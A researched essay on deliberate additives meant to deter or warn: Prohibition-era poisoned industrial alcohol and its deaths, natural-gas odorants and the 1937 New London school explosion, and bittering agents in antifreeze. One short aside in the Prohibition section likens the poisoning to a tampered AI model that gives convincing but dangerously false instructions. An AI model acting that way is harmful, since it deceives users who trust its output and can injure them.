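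According to The Saturday Evening Post's *Would the Government Deliberately Poison 10,000 Prohibition Violators?*, the Treasury had two reasons for increasing the methanol. More methanol would make the alcohol harder to purify, which is plausible because methanol behaves so much like ethanol. The government also expected Americans to give up bootleg liquor once they heard how poisonous it might be. An additive can make alcohol harder to purify without being deadly, but frightening drinkers depends on the danger being real and on the drinkers believing in it.

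### The argument over poison

Wayne Wheeler of the Anti-Saloon League, the main lobby for Prohibition, defended the formula. He said the government had no duty to supply drinkable alcohol when the Constitution forbade it, and that anyone who drank industrial alcohol was "a deliberate suicide". He added that rooting out a bad habit takes many lives and many years. The League also argued that legal liquor had killed far more people than denatured alcohol would.

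Charles Norris, New York City's chief medical examiner, replied that the government "knows it is not stopping drinking by putting poison in alcohol". He held the government morally, though not legally, responsible for the deaths because officials knew that people determined to drink were swallowing the poison every day.

Senator Edward Edwards of New Jersey called the poisoning of industrial alcohol "legalized murder". According to TIME's *The Senate*, the Senate adopted his resolution asking the Treasury Secretary what part the Anti-Saloon League had played in choosing the poisons. Senator Reed said that only someone with "the instincts of a wild beast" would want to kill or blind a man for taking a drink. Each year, when the Treasury's budget came up, opponents of Prohibition proposed removing the lethal ingredients, and the majority voted the proposal down.

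Drinkers knew that some bottles were dangerous but had no way to tell which. Bootleggers sold renatured alcohol as whiskey or gin, and the Prohibition Unit's own chief chemist said in 1923 that only a thorough laboratory analysis could detect wood alcohol, The Saturday Evening Post notes. Wheeler's remark that men would "gamble with their lives" for a drink was therefore more accurate than his talk of suicide in the same statement, which assumes that they knew what they were drinking.

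The Treasury could have kept Prohibition and looked for a less deadly additive, so the League's comparison with deaths from legal liquor is also irrelevant. To justify the poison, its defenders needed to show that it reduced drinking more than a merely disgusting additive would have, and they had little evidence of that. The Wickersham Commission judged that drinking had increased steadily after the first few years of Prohibition. That increase fits Norris's claim but doesn't isolate the effect of the 1927 formula.

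Another objection is that the poison harmed the wrong person. A bootlegger who purified the alcohol badly kept the money, while the customer went blind. Poorer customers ran the greater risk. *Americans knew their booze was poisoned—and drank it anyway* (Ravenna, 2025) points out that wealthy Americans could get medicinal whiskey or drink on cruises abroad, while working-class people and people of colour often drank whatever was available. Seymour Lowman, who succeeded Andrews at the Treasury, did not seem troubled by this. He said in 1927 that poisoned liquor was quickly killing drinkers on the fringes of society, and that "a good job will have been done" if the country became sober as a result.

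Snopes' *Did the U.S. Government Purposely Poison 10,000 Americans During Prohibition?* (2017) found no evidence that the government set out to kill drinkers. Blum, who has written a book on the period, told Ravenna much the same, but added that officials eventually knew they were killing people and did not stop. Whether officials intended the deaths or only foresaw them matters less for judging the policy than for a murder charge, because a government that foresees deaths still needs a benefit large enough to outweigh them and a good reason for rejecting safer methods.

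The same objection would apply to an AI model designed to give convincing but dangerously false instructions once someone had tampered with it. The person harmed might have downloaded the model without knowing it had been altered.

### How many people died

Popular accounts often say the poisoning programme killed 10,000 people. Blum gave that number in a 2010 Slate article, attributing it to "some estimates". Snopes traced the claim to her article and noted that she did not say where the estimate came from. The Saturday Evening Post found the number in Edward Behr's book *Prohibition* and reported that nobody seemed to know how anyone had arrived at it. Ravenna's article nevertheless raises it to "more than 10,000" deaths in the text and "tens of thousands" in a picture caption.

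Blum writes that poisonous alcohol made 1,200 people ill in New York City in 1926 and killed 400 of them, and that deaths there rose to 700 in 1927. Behr gives 750 deaths for 1926. The Saturday Evening Post repeats the 400 and 700 without mentioning New York, so readers could easily mistake them for national totals. If the city had lost 700 people every year from 1927 to 1933, the total would have been 4,900, so 10,000 for the whole country is not absurd. But that calculation assumes that 1927 was a typical year and that the denaturing rules caused every death.

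Sources disagree on how many people died over Christmas 1926, in the most famous outbreak. A wire report of 27 December, reproduced in US Deadly Events' *1926*, counted 11 dead in New York. Ravenna gives 23. Blum gives 31, with eight deaths by Christmas and another 23 over the next two days. She also presents the outbreak as the first result of the deadlier formulas, but that is hard to reconcile with a *Chicago Tribune* headline of 30 December, listed by Snopes, which said alcohol would get its "double poison ration" on 1 January. The 1927 increase could not have caused the Christmas deaths, but denaturing may still have caused some of them, because the older formulas also contained methanol.

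Many victims of wood alcohol had probably never drunk denatured alcohol. In 1928, 33 people died in Manhattan in three days, most of them from wood alcohol, according to TIME's *No Beverage*. Street vendors sold a drink called "smoke" for five or ten cents a glass. It was usually ethanol with colouring, but sellers had suddenly switched to wood alcohol, an industrial product also sold on its own. A less toxic denaturant would not have saved those customers. A federal grand jury investigated wood-alcohol poisoning that year and concluded that the federal government was not responsible.

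Evidence from seized liquor is no clearer. The Saturday Evening Post says that 98 per cent of the 480,000 gallons seized in New York in 1926 contained poisonous additives. Andrews also gave a figure of 98 per cent for seizures that year, but he said the liquor was "adulterated", by which he mostly meant whiskey stretched with alcohol and water. When Reed asked whether he meant poisonous, Andrews said no. His figure and the Post's may describe different samples, and in any case a trace of poison is not a fatal dose. Denatured alcohol certainly killed people, but nobody has published a reliable count of the deaths.

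### Alcotate

In one week in 1930, ten men in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, shared a dozen pint bottles. Seven died and three went blind, and TIME blamed wood alcohol that the Treasury used as a denaturant. That same week James Doran, the director of the Bureau of Industrial Alcohol, announced a replacement called alcotate, which would make drinkers feel sick without killing or blinding them. Treasury chemists had spent three years looking for such a substance. Alcotate was a by-product of refining Californian petroleum, and Doran compared its smell to spoiled eggs and garlic. The bureau kept the formula secret and planned to start using it around 1 January 1931.

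Both supporters and opponents of Prohibition were pleased. Supporters in Congress joked that if the additive had "all the effects of a sea voyage", drinkers would have only themselves to blame. Fiorello La Guardia, a New York congressman who opposed Prohibition, called it "but one concession".

Doran was confident that nobody could distil alcotate out of alcohol. The Treasury had once been just as confident about antifreeze, and the Wickersham report, published within weeks of his announcement, suggested that a good chemist would eventually manage it. The better argument for alcotate is that if a bootlegger failed to remove all of it, customers would probably stop buying from him, whereas leftover methanol could blind them.

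A harmless additive can still lead to poisoning if people replace it with a toxic one, as happened with Jamaica ginger, a patent medicine that was up to 95 per cent alcohol. The government required bottles sold without a prescription to contain a large amount of bitter ginger extract, which few people would drink for pleasure. Some manufacturers replaced the extract with an industrial plasticiser that looked similar and tasted better, Ravenna writes. The plasticiser turned out to be a slow-acting nerve poison. Estimates of the number of people it affected range from 50,000 to 100,000, many of whom suffered paralysis or a permanent limp.

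### How much alcohol bootleggers diverted

Estimates of diversion are hard to compare because officials used two kinds of gallon. A wine gallon is an ordinary American gallon of liquid, whatever its strength. A proof gallon is half alcohol, so a wine gallon of 95 per cent industrial alcohol counts as 1.9 proof gallons. The last column of the table converts each estimate to pure alcohol on that basis.

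| Period | Source of the estimate | Amount | Pure alcohol, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1920s | Popular accounts, crediting the Treasury | 60 million gallons a year, type not stated | 30 to 57 million gallons |
| Year to June 1926 | Doran | 13 million gallons, probably wine gallons | 12 million gallons |
| Year to June 1930 | Director of Prohibition | 9 million proof gallons | 4.5 million gallons |
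| Year to June 1930 | A statistician cited by the Wickersham Commission | 15 million proof gallons | 7.5 million gallons |

The largest estimate of how much industrial alcohol bootleggers took, 60 million gallons, is also the weakest. Popular accounts such as History Collection's *The US Government Poisoned Alcohol to Enforce Prohibition* repeat it. Doran, who was Commissioner of Prohibition before he moved to the alcohol bureau, told Fisher that the country had produced 105 million wine gallons of industrial alcohol in the year to June 1926. If bootleggers took 60 million of those, they took more than half of the industry's output. According to Lemann, the Bureau of Prohibition gave an almost identical number, 59.9 million proof gallons, as its estimate of what illegal stills could have produced in the year to June 1930.

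Doran's figure of 13 million gallons may be too low. Mills thought that the New York plants alone had been diverting about ten million gallons a year. The sudden drop in Philadelphia would account for another 14 million if the January rate had lasted a whole year and all the missing alcohol had gone to bootleggers. Those are large assumptions, and some of the missing output may have been lawful business that moved to other plants. Doran also had an interest in making the problem look manageable, and Fisher, an economist who supported Prohibition, readily printed his figures. *Alcohol and Al Capone* (Allen, 1931), a chapter of popular history, gives 13 to 15 million gallons for the middle of the decade.

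The Wickersham Commission called all such estimates "largely conjectural". Officials looked at how much alcohol businesses withdrew under the formulas that were easiest to abuse, how much those businesses plausibly needed, and what share of seized samples contained recovered denatured alcohol. The commission disliked the last measure because it counted samples without accounting for the size of each seizure.

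If Doran meant wine gallons, diversion fell between 1926 and 1930 by nearly two-thirds on the official estimate, or by about 40 per cent on the statistician's. If he meant proof gallons, it fell by less than a third on the official estimate and rose slightly on the statistician's. He probably meant wine gallons, since he gave his estimate alongside a production total in that unit. That reading also fits the commission's judgment that conditions had improved since 1926, though the commission still thought the amount "much too large".

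### Why diversion fell

The commission credited the improvement partly to better control. By June 1930 the country had only five truly independent denaturing plants, by Lemann's count. Fewer than 30 companies held permits to produce industrial alcohol, so officials could investigate each one carefully. From 1928 the government also set an annual national quota and divided it among the plants, which left less surplus alcohol to sell. Doran's bureau also helped by cutting the number of formulas for completely denatured alcohol from six to two and making the remaining two harder to abuse.

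Modern plants ran too fast for government inspectors to carry out the tests these controls required, and many inspectors did not know enough chemistry or physics to judge how much a plant was making. The commission thought the best protection against large thefts was the honesty of the few big producers, and it worried about what would happen if bootleggers put more pressure on those producers.

Bootleggers had also found a better source of alcohol in illegal distilling. In its chapter *Enforcement*, the commission describes how illegal distillers developed faster equipment and cheaper raw materials until they became the "chief source of supply". American production of one such material, corn sugar, rose from 157 million pounds in 1919 to 896 million in 1929 without any obvious lawful explanation. Agents destroyed many stills, but the owners treated the losses as a business expense and quickly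 built new ones. According to official estimates for 1930, illegal stills supplied nearly seven times as much alcohol as diversion did.

This was substitution, much as some users of the painkiller OxyContin moved to other opioids after its manufacturer made the tablets harder to abuse. The fall in diversion is therefore a poor measure of success, since a drinker who switched from renatured alcohol to moonshine was still drinking. The drop in Philadelphia suggests that supervision had some effect of its own, because new stills could hardly have replaced more than a million gallons in a month. But nobody can say how much of the later decline came from tighter rules and how much from bootleggers losing interest in industrial alcohol.

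The commission expected that interest to return because chemists had learned to make alcohol cheaply from oil and natural gas. This synthetic alcohol threatened to take over the main market for completely denatured alcohol and leave distillers with expensive plants and few customers. The commission thought the surest way to stop diversion was to remove the enormous profits of the illegal trade. Repeal removed most of those profits in December 1933, when Americans could buy legal liquor again, and the purpose of denaturing was once more to protect a tax.

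## Odorants in natural gas and propane

An odorant warns people about a gas leak but does not stop deliberate misuse, although a neighbour might smell the gas and call for help. According to a 2026 training presentation from the Wisconsin PSC, the state's utility regulator, companies odorize gas only to alert the public to a possible problem.

An odorant is easier to design than a denaturant because almost nobody gains anything by taking the smell out of cooking gas, whereas bootleggers hired chemists to get the additives out of industrial alcohol. People can still miss a leak if the odorant reacts with rust inside a tank, if they are asleep or have a poor sense of smell, or if nobody added an odorant to the gas. An explosion of unodorized gas killed almost 300 people at a Texas school in 1937.

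### How researchers settled on ethyl mercaptan

Methane, the main ingredient of natural gas, has no smell, but the gas that companies made from coal usually did. Dunn (2016), in *Fuel Gas Odorization*, traces deliberate odorizing to the 1880s, when producers added ethyl mercaptan to water gas, a fuel made of hydrogen and carbon monoxide. Ethyl mercaptan is a sulfur compound that smells like rotting cabbage.

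Some of the early American research was about mines. In 1918 the US Bureau of Mines experimented with smells as a fire alarm at a shaft in Butte, Montana, where 162 men had died in a fire because word of it spread too slowly. A scented liquid released into the air supply would spread through the whole mine in minutes. The experimenters started with pleasant smells, but miners who smelled violets or roses did not run, according to TIME's *Mine Stench*. They then tried butyl mercaptan, which smells like garlic. The miners could presumably smell the roses, but a pleasant smell gave them no reason to leave.

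The bureau also studied warning agents for fuel gas between 1919 and 1931. When a gas company manager in Ohio asked for help surveying his pipes in Franklin and Middletown, the bureau used the survey to find out whether the smell of a leak from a buried pipe would pass through the soil and reach people above ground (Sayers, Fieldner and colleagues, 1930, *Use of Ethyl Mercaptan to Detect Leaks in Natural-Gas Distribution Systems*).

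According to Dunn, the 1931 study *Warning Agents for Fuel Gases* considered chemicals that irritate the eyes and nose or cause sneezing, as well as those that smell. Many of the candidates were too toxic or corrosive to put in a gas supply. The study concluded that ethyl mercaptan was the most effective at "causing complaints of leaks", followed by the irritant crotonaldehyde. Complaints were a sensible measure because a smell protects people only if someone who notices it acts on it.

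### A known remedy that no law required

According to Crump's *When Natural Gas Had No Smell* (2024), many utilities were voluntarily odorizing their gas by the mid-1930s. Texas did not require odorization, and the inquiry into the school explosion found that nobody involved had broken a law.

One likely reason is that odorless gas was not yet a common household fuel. Natural gas came out of the ground with oil, and producers treated most of it as waste because it was hard to transport in bulk. Long-distance gas pipeline networks came only after the Second World War. Crump's own explanation is that people knew the dangers, but safety regulations had not kept pace with the growing use of gas in buildings.

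Texas's 1920 gas law dealt with price and supply. *Gas Utilities and Pipeline Safety*, a history by the Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's oil and gas industry, describes two winters of gas shortages around Dallas and Fort Worth. The main supplier, Lone Star Gas, wanted higher rates and bitterly opposed regulation. The legislature rejected one bill before passing the law in June 1920, which let cities set gas rates and let companies appeal to the commission. The commission did not get authority over odorants until 1937.

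### The New London school explosion

New London was a small community in the East Texas oilfield, and oil had made its school district one of the richest rural districts in the country. The district built a new school in 1932. The original design had a central boiler, but the school board chose cheaper gas heaters in individual rooms. The building had a large, mostly unused crawlspace under the main floor, with two doors and four small vents.

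The school bought its gas from a utility until January 1937. Nearby, the Parade Gasoline Company extracted liquid fuel from raw natural gas and piped the leftover "residue" gas back to the oilfield, where most of it was burned off. Homes and businesses in the area often tapped such pipes for free fuel. The school board decided to do the same to avoid a heating bill of $150 to $300 a month (accounts differ). Two bus drivers, a janitor and a local welder made the connection.

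Students and teachers complained of headaches in the week before the explosion. The superintendent and several board members met on 18 March to look for the cause, and a janitor searched the crawlspace that morning. That afternoon a teacher in the basement workshop switched on an electric sander, and a spark from it ignited gas that had collected in the crawlspace. The explosion lifted the floor, buckled the walls and brought down the roof.

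Investigators considered dynamite, sewer gas and gas seeping from the ground before they decided that gas had leaked from the pipe in the crawlspace. They could not identify the faulty joint because the explosion had destroyed the plumbing. They concluded that the residue gas was not much more dangerous than the gas the school used to buy. The crew who had connected the residue gas were not plumbers and may not have checked for leaks.

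Sources disagree on the number of deaths. In the Bureau of Mines report, *Explosion In School Building At New London, Tex., March 18, 1937*, Parker (1937) counted 280 pupils and 14 teachers, a total of 294. Crump gives the same total but divides it into 270 students and 24 adults. The Railroad Commission's history gives 293. The American Oil and Gas Historical Society gives 298 and adds that dozens more later died of their injuries. Dunn's figure of 239 is far below the others and may be 293 with the last two digits swapped.

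An odorant would probably have given the school some warning, though perhaps not much. The janitor who searched the crawlspace lit a match to see better, and nothing exploded, so either the leak had not started or the gas was still too thin to burn. If gas was already there, a strong odorant might have revealed it hours before the explosion. If the leak began later, someone upstairs would have had to smell it through a thick concrete floor. Crump notes that any natural smell in the residue gas was little help because the whole town smelled of petroleum.

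### The Texas law and its spread

By 22 March a Texas state representative, Fred Knetsch, had introduced a bill to require an odorant, according to a newspaper report quoted in *The Evolution of the Texas Railroad Commission and its Historic Dedication to Safety* (TXOGA, 2018), a history from the state's oil and gas trade association. The legislature passed House Bill 1017, which gave the Railroad Commission power to make rules on odorizing, and the commission began enforcing them on 27 July. *Texas Tragedies That Inspired Innovation* (Brown, 2024) instead mentions House Bill 792, but the governor signed that bill in July 1939, almost two years after the commission began enforcing its rules.

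The law created a market for odorizing equipment, and within months Peerless Manufacturing, a Dallas company, was selling a machine that measured liquid odorant into a gas stream and adjusted for changes in flow and pressure. One of its two inventors had helped in the rescue at New London. According to Invention and Technology's *Meter-type Gas Odorizer*, one of these machines was in use from 1942 to 1992 and ran for 25 years without maintenance.

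Other states followed Texas. Elswick (2007), in *Odor now added to natural gas*, reports that federal requirements became law later in 1937. This is probably a mistake, because Dunn and Crump both trace federal regulation to the Natural Gas Pipeline Safety Act of 1968, and the current federal rule dates from 1970.

### Whether the law would have covered the school's gas

The new law might not have applied to the gas that destroyed the school. The newspaper described Knetsch's bill as covering "gas sold to the public", and Parade was sending this gas back to the oilfield to be burned, not selling it.

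Witnesses at the military inquiry disagreed about whether Parade knew of the connection. A company official testified that he first heard of it when someone asked him to shut off the gas after the explosion, according to *New London Explosion*, a wire report from that week. The school board's president denied stealing the gas and said the board had dealt with "the proper authorities". But the school superintendent, W. C. Shaw, testified that the school took the gas without permission, according to the New Zealand Herald's *School Explosion* (1937). Both sides may have been partly right, since oil companies generally knew about such taps and ignored them.

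Today's Texas law is broader than the newspaper's description of the 1937 bill. The Texas Utilities Code's *Railroad Commission to Investigate Use of Gas Malodorants* covers businesses that handle, store, sell or distribute odorless gas for private or commercial use, or that supply it to a public building. If Parade knew about the tap, a lawyer might argue that it was supplying a public building, but this would be much harder to argue if Parade did not know.

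The commission's detailed rule, which Justia reproduces as it stood in March 2024, exempts gas for gasoline extraction plants and oilfield work. But anyone who uses that gas to heat offices or living quarters must odorize it. On an oil lease, the supplier must make sure the gas is odorized. A school is not clearly an office or living quarters. Even if it were, the user responsible for odorizing the gas might have been the school board, which had sent two bus drivers and a janitor to connect the pipe.

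Texas could have closed this gap by making producers odorize all their gas, including gas they meant to burn off. That would have protected anyone who tapped a pipe, with or without permission. But producers would have had to buy odorant for gas that had no customers, and chemical plants would have had to remove the odorant from the gas they used.

Paul Wehnert, an executive at a leak-detection company, told Hart Energy that the immediate effect of the disaster was to stop the public from taking gas directly from producers unless it was adequately odorized. If he is right, the law may have protected people like New London's pupils mainly by ending the supply of free gas. A rule that AI companies must mark the images their models produce would have a similar gap, since it would not affect someone who already had a model at home that didn't mark its images.

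### The one-fifth standard

Gas mixed with air burns only within a certain range of concentrations. Below the bottom of that range, called the lower explosive limit, there is too little gas for a flame to spread. *Odorization of gas* (section 192.625 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations) requires that a person with a normal sense of smell be able to detect the gas readily at one-fifth of that limit.

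Methane has a lower explosive limit of about 5 per cent in air, so the threshold is about 1 per cent. Propane forms an explosive mixture at a lower concentration, so people must be able to smell it at a lower concentration too. *Odorant Level Verification Regarding Jurisdictional LPG Systems* (Kenny, 2021) uses a limit of 2.1 per cent for propane, which gives a threshold of 0.42 per cent. The table also includes the New London gas, which exploded in laboratory tests at concentrations from about 4 per cent. It converts each threshold to a volume of gas spread evenly through a kitchen of 30 cubic metres.

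| Gas | Lower explosive limit | One-fifth of the limit | Gas in the kitchen at one-fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | About 5% | 1% | 300 litres |
| Propane | 2.1% | 0.42% | 126 litres |
| New London residue gas | About 4% | 0.8% | 240 litres |

The margin gives people time to act. If a steady leak fills a closed room evenly, the gas reaches the threshold in about a fifth of the time it takes to become explosive. A leak that takes an hour to reach 5 per cent methane passes 1 per cent after about 12 minutes, which leaves 48 minutes to open a window and get out. A broken pipe might bring the same room to 5 per cent in five minutes, which would leave the occupants four minutes.

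The federal rule is a performance standard. It sets the result a company must achieve but lets the company choose the chemical and dose, so the company can use more odorant where its pipes absorb some of it, or none if the gas already smells strongly enough. The American rules for completely denatured alcohol, by contrast, list exact quantities of each additive.

The rule requires that the odorant not harm people, materials or pipes, and that the fumes from burning it not be toxic or corrosive. No more than 2.5 parts of it may dissolve in 100 parts of water, presumably so that damp in a pipe or the ground does not wash it out. Unlike a denaturant, the odorant does not have to be hard for someone to remove deliberately.

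Propane usually travels by truck and sits in tanks, so an industry code, NFPA 58, covers much of it. The code, as quoted by Dunn, requires suppliers to odorize propane before it reaches a bulk plant and uses the same one-fifth threshold. Some propane reaches customers through pipes. The federal pipeline safety agency explained in a letter about the propane company AmeriGas (PHMSA, 2017) that the industry code prevails where it conflicts with the federal rule, but operators must follow the federal rule on any subject the code leaves out.

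### Testing and penalties

Gas companies have to test their gas regularly with an instrument to find the concentration at which the smell becomes readily detectable. The instrument mixes gas with air in known proportions, but a person has to sniff the mixture and judge whether they can readily smell the gas. ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Natural Gas Odor Intensity* describes a procedure for this test.

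The federal rule does not define "periodic". Texas requires a test at least once a calendar year, far enough from the odorizing equipment to be representative of the gas in the system. A company that buys gas already odorized must test it every quarter. Companies that add the odorant themselves must also record, at least quarterly, how much they used and how much gas they treated. Those records would reveal an empty odorant tank, but only the sniff test can show whether odorant added to the gas failed to reach the customer.

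The federal requirements are lighter for the operator of a master meter, such as a landlord who buys gas through one meter and pipes it to tenants. This operator can comply by getting written confirmation from the supplier that the gas contains enough odorant and by doing sniff tests at the far ends of the system.

Federal law allows civil penalties for each day that an operator breaks a pipeline safety rule, and criminal penalties for knowing and wilful violations. These penalties give a utility good reason to keep its odorizer working, because inspectors can find a company with a fixed network. They would have been less of a deterrent to the people who connected New London's pipe.

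### Gas that does not need an odorant

Most of the exemptions cover places where few people would smell a leak and industries that can't use odorized gas. The federal rule applies to all distribution lines, which carry gas to customers. It applies to long-distance transmission lines only in the two most densely populated of four classes of location, and even there it has exceptions. For example, a line can carry unodorized gas through a town if at least half of its length beyond the town runs through sparsely populated areas.

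Some industrial plants may receive unodorized gas because the odorant would spoil their product, weaken a catalyst or leave a chemical reaction incomplete. This exemption covers only transmission lines already supplying such a plant with unodorized gas before 5 May 1975. Gas regulators had an easier decision than the officials who approved milder denaturants for particular trades, because a factory that receives unodorized gas has little reason to divert it to kitchens. The gas mainly endangers the factory's own workers and neighbours.

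### When people do not smell the gas

Odorant can disappear from gas before anyone smells it, a problem engineers call odor fade. The walls of new steel pipes absorb mercaptan until they are saturated, so gas can enter a new pipe with a strong smell and leave with hardly any. In propane tanks, rust can turn the mercaptan into compounds that smell weaker. Soil can filter odorant out of gas that leaks from an underground pipe, so the gas may seep into a basement without a smell. The Ohio trials of 1930 were meant to investigate this effect of soil.

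Propane is especially vulnerable to odor fade because the supplier adds the odorant early, and the gas may then spend months in a dealer's tank and a customer's tank. Nobody is likely to test it after delivery. A natural gas company can test at the far end of its network, but that will not detect odor fade in gas that has leaked into the ground.

Even when the odorant reaches the room, some people will not smell it. In *Smell of danger*, Cain and Turk (1985) reviewed the evidence on propane odorants. Laboratory tests suggested that the average person could smell the gas before it reached one-fifth of its lower limit of flammability, but those tests generally left out people with a poor sense of smell, especially older people. The legal standard also leaves them out because it refers to a person with "a normal sense of smell", so a company can meet it and still leave some customers without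 a warning.

Cain and Turk also noted that some people who could smell an odorant when told to sniff might not notice it otherwise, or might notice a smell and not know that it meant gas. Older men seemed particularly prone to this. A test that asks people to sniff therefore overestimates how well an odorant protects someone cooking dinner or watching television. The review is four decades old, and ASTM has since published its standard test for natural gas, but better testing of the gas does not help customers who cannot recognise the smell.

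People also get used to smells, so someone sitting in a room while gas slowly builds up may stop noticing it, although a visitor would smell it at the door. Sleeping people are much less likely to react to a smell than to a loud noise, so a leak at night can reach a dangerous concentration without waking anyone in the house.

Some leaks never produce enough gas to smell. Suppose fresh air replaces all the air in the 30-cubic-metre kitchen every two hours, and the gas mixes evenly. With a leak of 150 litres of methane an hour, about what a medium burner on a cooker uses, the concentration would level off at roughly 1 per cent. The standard doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a smaller leak, though people with a good sense of smell often would. Such a leak is unlikely to cause an explosion unless the gas collects in a cupboard or under a ceiling. But it can continue for years, and methane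 is a powerful greenhouse gas. The odorant was designed to prevent explosions, and it is a poor way to find leaks that matter mainly for the climate.

### Lives saved, false alarms and complaints

Odorants have probably prevented many deaths, but nobody has a good count. The historian Archie McDonald told Elswick that the laws following New London had probably saved "hundreds, if not thousands" of lives, and Crump calls the number countless. Neither gives a calculation. One would be difficult to make because Texas began to license engineers in the same year and plumbers a decade later, and pipes, heaters and building codes have all changed since. The better evidence is that people with no training report leaks every day because they smell the odorant.

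The equipment and chemicals are cheap compared with the gas. Much of the cost comes from responding to calls. A gas company has to respond promptly to every report of a smell in or near a building, and the caller usually can't tell a loose fitting on a cooker from a broken main. Too much odorant raises this cost because people then report tiny leaks as emergencies. The federal rule forbids "wide variations" in the dose. In a 1973 interpretation, quoted in an Iowa Utilities Commission (2022) training presentation, federal regulators said operators should avoid changes that "could cause unwarranted public reaction".

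A very large release can make the odorant itself a nuisance. In October 2015, a well at the Aliso Canyon gas storage field near Los Angeles began to leak and continued for almost four months. Residents complained of headaches, nausea and nosebleeds, which health officials attributed mainly to the odorants, and thousands of households moved out temporarily. The smell made everyone aware of the leak, but nobody could turn it off once it had served that purpose.

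### Sulfur, fuel cells and hydrogen

Even very low concentrations of the sulfur in mercaptans can damage fuel cells, which make electricity from a fuel without burning it. A fuel cell that runs on odorized natural gas therefore needs equipment to remove the odorant first. This is one of the few cases in which a legitimate user wants to undo the alteration. The user has to pay for the equipment, and gas that leaks after the odorant is removed has no smell.

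Hydrogen makes the problem harder because fuel cells are one of its main uses. *Odorization of Gas*, a US Department of Transportation page archived in 2008, rated the problem highly critical. At that time nobody had found an odorant compatible with hydrogen, and the department considered it impractical to install removal equipment at every point of use. An odorant also has to travel with the gas, and hydrogen molecules are so small and light that they can pass through gaps much faster than a mercaptan.

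The federal rule now exempts hydrogen in transmission lines if a manufacturer will use it as a raw material. Distribution lines have no similar exemption, so a company that piped pure hydrogen to homes would still have to add an odorant. Hydrogen has a lower explosive limit of about 4 per cent, so the smell would have to be readily detectable at 0.8 per cent, a fifth of that limit.

### Electronic detectors as a second layer

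An electronic detector avoids many of these problems because it responds to the gas itself. Odor fade doesn't affect it, its alarm can wake people, and it works for those who have lost their sense of smell. Dunn reviewed the difficulties with odorants, including tests of propane in the 1970s, and concluded that flammable gas detectors "offer an added level of safety".

Dunn described using detectors in addition to the odorant, and there are good reasons to keep both. An odorant reaches every customer on the network, including those who have never thought about gas safety. A detector protects only a household that has bought one, put it in the right place and kept it powered. The right place depends on the fuel, because methane rises and propane sinks. A detector near the ceiling might be slow to detect a propane leak at floor level.

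Detectors would be most useful where the odorant is least reliable, such as in homes with older residents, bedrooms near gas appliances, and basements that gas could enter through the soil. They would also protect people whose gas was never odorized. New London's school board had no practical way to install them. Wehnert told Hart Energy that before 1937, companies generally looked for leaks by walking along their pipes and checking for dead plants.

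## Bittering agents in antifreeze and household products

A gas odorant can warn people before a leak harms them, but a bittering agent has no effect until the product is in the mouth, so it can only limit how much a child or an animal swallows. Young children clearly dislike the taste in trials, but researchers who examined American poison-centre records found no sign that bittering antifreeze had made poisonings rarer or milder.

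### Denatonium benzoate

Most manufacturers that want to make a product bitter use denatonium benzoate, whose best-known brand is Bitrex. In the usual account, chemists at an Edinburgh drug company discovered it by accident in 1958 while looking for new local anaesthetics. It is a derivative of lignocaine, which dentists use to numb the mouth.

Denatonium benzoate's first large market was denatured alcohol, and the European Union's common formula for denaturing alcohol still includes it. Payne and Tracy (1995), in *Denatonium Benzoate Use to Mitigate Pesticide Ingestion*, wrote that it had been used as a denaturant for over 30 years and that manufacturers had only recently begun adding it to pesticides, car products and household goods. Both worked for chemical companies, and Payne's employer, Macfarlan Smith, made the compound. Deterring a toddler is in one way easier than deterring someone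 who drinks denatured alcohol, because a toddler who finds a bottle under the sink has no particular reason to keep drinking.

People can taste denatonium at 50 parts per billion, according to the National Capital Poison Center's *Taste aversive agents*. Humans have about 25 types of bitter receptor, and denatonium activates several of them. Many plant poisons are bitter, so a strong reaction to small amounts probably helped our ancestors avoid them. Antifreeze laws typically require 30 to 50 parts per million of denatonium, which is 600 to 1,000 times the concentration people can taste but only an eighth to a fifth of a gram per gallon.

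Such a small dose rarely affects how a product works, although manufacturers have to check. Payne and Tracy describe a standard procedure for testing whether the compound remains stable in a new product and how much of it human tasters need to notice the bitterness. The alternatives are harder to use because, according to the trade association HCPA (2021), sucrose octaacetate and several bitter plant compounds do not dissolve well. HCPA also cites a database that lists denatonium in more than 70 consumer products, including laundry detergents, air fresheners and glass cleaners.

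Denatonium is poisonous in large amounts. HCPA puts the dose that kills half of a group of rats at 485 to 740 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. If children were as sensitive as rats, a 12-kilogram child would have to swallow more than 100 kilograms of antifreeze to reach that dose. But nobody has studied the compound's safety when people swallow it, according to the National Capital Poison Center's *Taste changes don't stop poisonings*. The taste can also bother people who don't intend to swallow anything. During the coronavirus pandemic, a man who used a denatonium spray to test the fit of face masks called the center because he felt sick after work and could still taste it on his lips.

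### Antifreeze laws

Most antifreeze consists mainly of ethylene glycol, a sweet liquid that the body converts into acids that can cause kidney failure, coma and death. A drug called fomepizole blocks the conversion if the patient reaches a hospital in time.

In 1991 Oregon became the first American state to require a bittering agent. The law covered consumer car products containing at least 10 per cent ethylene glycol, or at least 4 per cent methanol, a common ingredient of windscreen-washer fluid. It set the dose at 30 to 50 parts per million, and in practice only denatonium was bitter enough to comply. Mullins and Horowitz (2004), in *Was it necessary to add Bitrex (denatonium benzoate) to automotive products?*, date the statute to 1995 and treat that year as the start of bittering.

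California followed in 2002, nine years after its governor vetoed an earlier bill, and New Mexico in 2005. Dog poisonings were a major reason for these laws. The Californian who revived the bill and Kathy McCoy, a sponsor of the New Mexico law, had each lost a family dog to antifreeze. Albuquerque named its own ordinance after Scooby, a golden retriever that died of antifreeze poisoning.

A Senate subcommittee considered a national requirement at a July 2005 hearing, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 1110, The Engine Coolant and Antifreeze Bittering Agent Act of 2005* (2006). Jeffrey Bye of Prestone, the best-selling American brand, explained why manufacturers now supported a national rule. They had opposed the state laws, partly because Prestone shipped its antifreeze to retailers' distribution centres and could not closely control which state each bottle reached. By 2005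 eight more states were considering laws, all slightly different, and manufacturers preferred a single national rule. The bill would also make the suppliers of denatonium, rather than the antifreeze companies, liable for any harm the additive caused.

Bye said the bittering agent added less than three cents to the cost of a gallon of antifreeze, which then sold for four to six dollars, and that he knew of no damage to engines. But he also said that his company had no expertise in whether bittering agents worked. The industry's support is therefore evidence that the additive was cheap and a patchwork of laws was expensive, but little evidence of whether the additive prevented poisoning.

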